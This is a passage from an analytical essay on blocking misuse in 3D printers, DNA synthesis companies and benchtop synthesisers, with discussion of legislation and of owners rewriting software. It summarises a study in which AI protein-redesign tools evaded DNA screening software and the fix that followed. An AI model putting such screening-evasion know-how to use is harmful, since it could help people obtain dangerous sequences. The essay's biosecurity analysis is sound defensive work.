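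The check is harder still because a 3D printer receives only instructions for moving its parts, not a model of the object. The user normally starts with a three-dimensional model, which a program called a slicer divides into layers and converts into these instructions, known as G-code. The EFF argues that a printer cannot practically turn the instructions back into a model for comparison, so it would have to send every file to an online service. This would expose people's private designs to that service, and some manufacturers are legally required to keep their machines offline.

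The manufacturer could instead put the check in the slicer and make the printer accept only instructions that carry the slicer's digital signature. The EFF objects that owners would then have to use whatever slicer the manufacturer chose. Many hobbyists use open-source slicers and replace their printers' internal software, so they would lose something they value, and they would also be the people best able to undo the change. California's June bill called for regulators to consider designs compatible with open-source systems, but it is hard to see how a block could stay in place if the owner can rewrite the software around it.

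Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the New York and California legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere. He saw the legislation mostly as a political statement. The California Rifle & Pistol Association made a similar objection to the Senate committee and added that criminals could buy printers in other states.

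Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, told the committee that the technology already exists and that the state needs to act before someone makes a gun. It also stressed that many of the people arrested were teenagers. Its strongest figure is a 1,000 percent rise in recoveries of printed guns between 2020 and 2024, which is less informative than it sounds because a small starting number can produce a large percentage. Federal figures show that nearly 27,500 privately made guns were recovered in crimes and submitted to the authorities in 2023, but they do not separate printed guns from those built from kits.

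The June bill also allowed for imperfect blocking. Its standards would have set acceptable rates of missed guns and false alarms, and the blocking system would only have had to "substantially reduce the likelihood" of foreseeable attempts to get round it. This is much like the EU's test for image generators. It makes more sense than Washington's test, which requires the impossible and so gives manufacturers no useful target.

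Under such a standard, blocking could stop a curious 15-year-old who downloads a well-known design and presses print. It would probably do less to stop the 18-year-old described in Everytown's *Leading the way*, who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. Someone that committed would have good reason to find an older printer or replace the software on a new one. Doctorow's argument is strongest for 3D printers, because the owner has the machine at home and the forbidden objects have no fixed shape. Whether the benefit justifies checking every job on every new printer depends largely on how many gunmakers resemble the 15-year-old, and there is little evidence on that.

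American courts may also limit what states can require. The Senate committee saw little conflict with the right to bear arms, but it was unsure whether forcing companies to install particular software counts as compelled speech. Courts disagree about when computer code is speech.

### How companies screen orders for DNA

Most researchers who need synthetic DNA order it from a specialist company. The customer sends the sequence as a string of letters, and the company's software compares it with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Staff review close matches. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. A vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, so a match leads to an inquiry rather than an automatic refusal.

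Doctorow's argument has little force against this arrangement because the customer never touches the machine, and so can't get around a refusal by rewriting the company's software. The company can inspect every order, update its software overnight and keep records, much like the provider of a hosted model. It also sends a physical product to an address.

But the customer can go to a company that screens badly or not at all. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, screen orders under a shared protocol, and the consortium says they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Careful companies pay to review orders while less careful ones avoid that cost, which is a good reason for a law that binds them all.

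Governments have moved slowly towards requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. In the United States, a 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. It did not directly bind private buyers or companies that served only them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty across the EU.

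Good screening software can also miss harmful sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and other researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The software looks for similarity to known sequences, but a redesigned protein can do the same thing with a rather different sequence. Drug chemists exploit the same weakness when they alter a listed molecule.

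The researchers warned the software's suppliers before publishing and worked with them on a fix. The updated tools detected on average about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that the researchers considered most likely to work. The study relied on computer predictions, so it does not show how many of the missed proteins would have been harmful. The researchers also restricted access to details that might help someone misuse the work.

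A miss rate of 3 percent is low enough to make screening worthwhile, but too high for screening to be the only protection against a catastrophe. Screening is more useful because a would-be attacker has to give a name and address with each order and may attract attention by trying repeatedly. The fix shows an advantage of having few suppliers of screening software, because updating a handful of programs can protect much of the industry. Gun-blocking software could also be updated, but only on printers whose owners left it in place.

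Dangerous DNA is also easier to define than a gun part in some respects. Biologists broadly agree on many of the most dangerous viruses and toxins, and governments already keep lists of them. The harder cases are genes that many harmless organisms share with a dangerous one, and new proteins whose function nobody has tested. In those cases, knowing the customer may be more useful than improving the screening software, but a printer manufacturer has no comparable way to ask a hobbyist what a piece of pipe is for.

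### DNA machines in the customer's own laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers are small machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, which weakens the company's control. Doctorow's argument applies again here, because the owner could try to alter the software or keep the machine offline. American and British guidance therefore also covers the manufacturers, who can design the machines to check each sequence before making it.

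The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesiser still has more influence over its customers than the manufacturer of a 3D printer. It sells fewer machines, mostly to laboratories it can identify, and can check buyers before delivery. It also often supplies the special chemicals or cartridges the machines need, and can stop selling them to a customer who disables the screening. A 3D printer needs only cheap plastic that anyone can buy, and a downloaded open-weight model needs nothing further from its developer.
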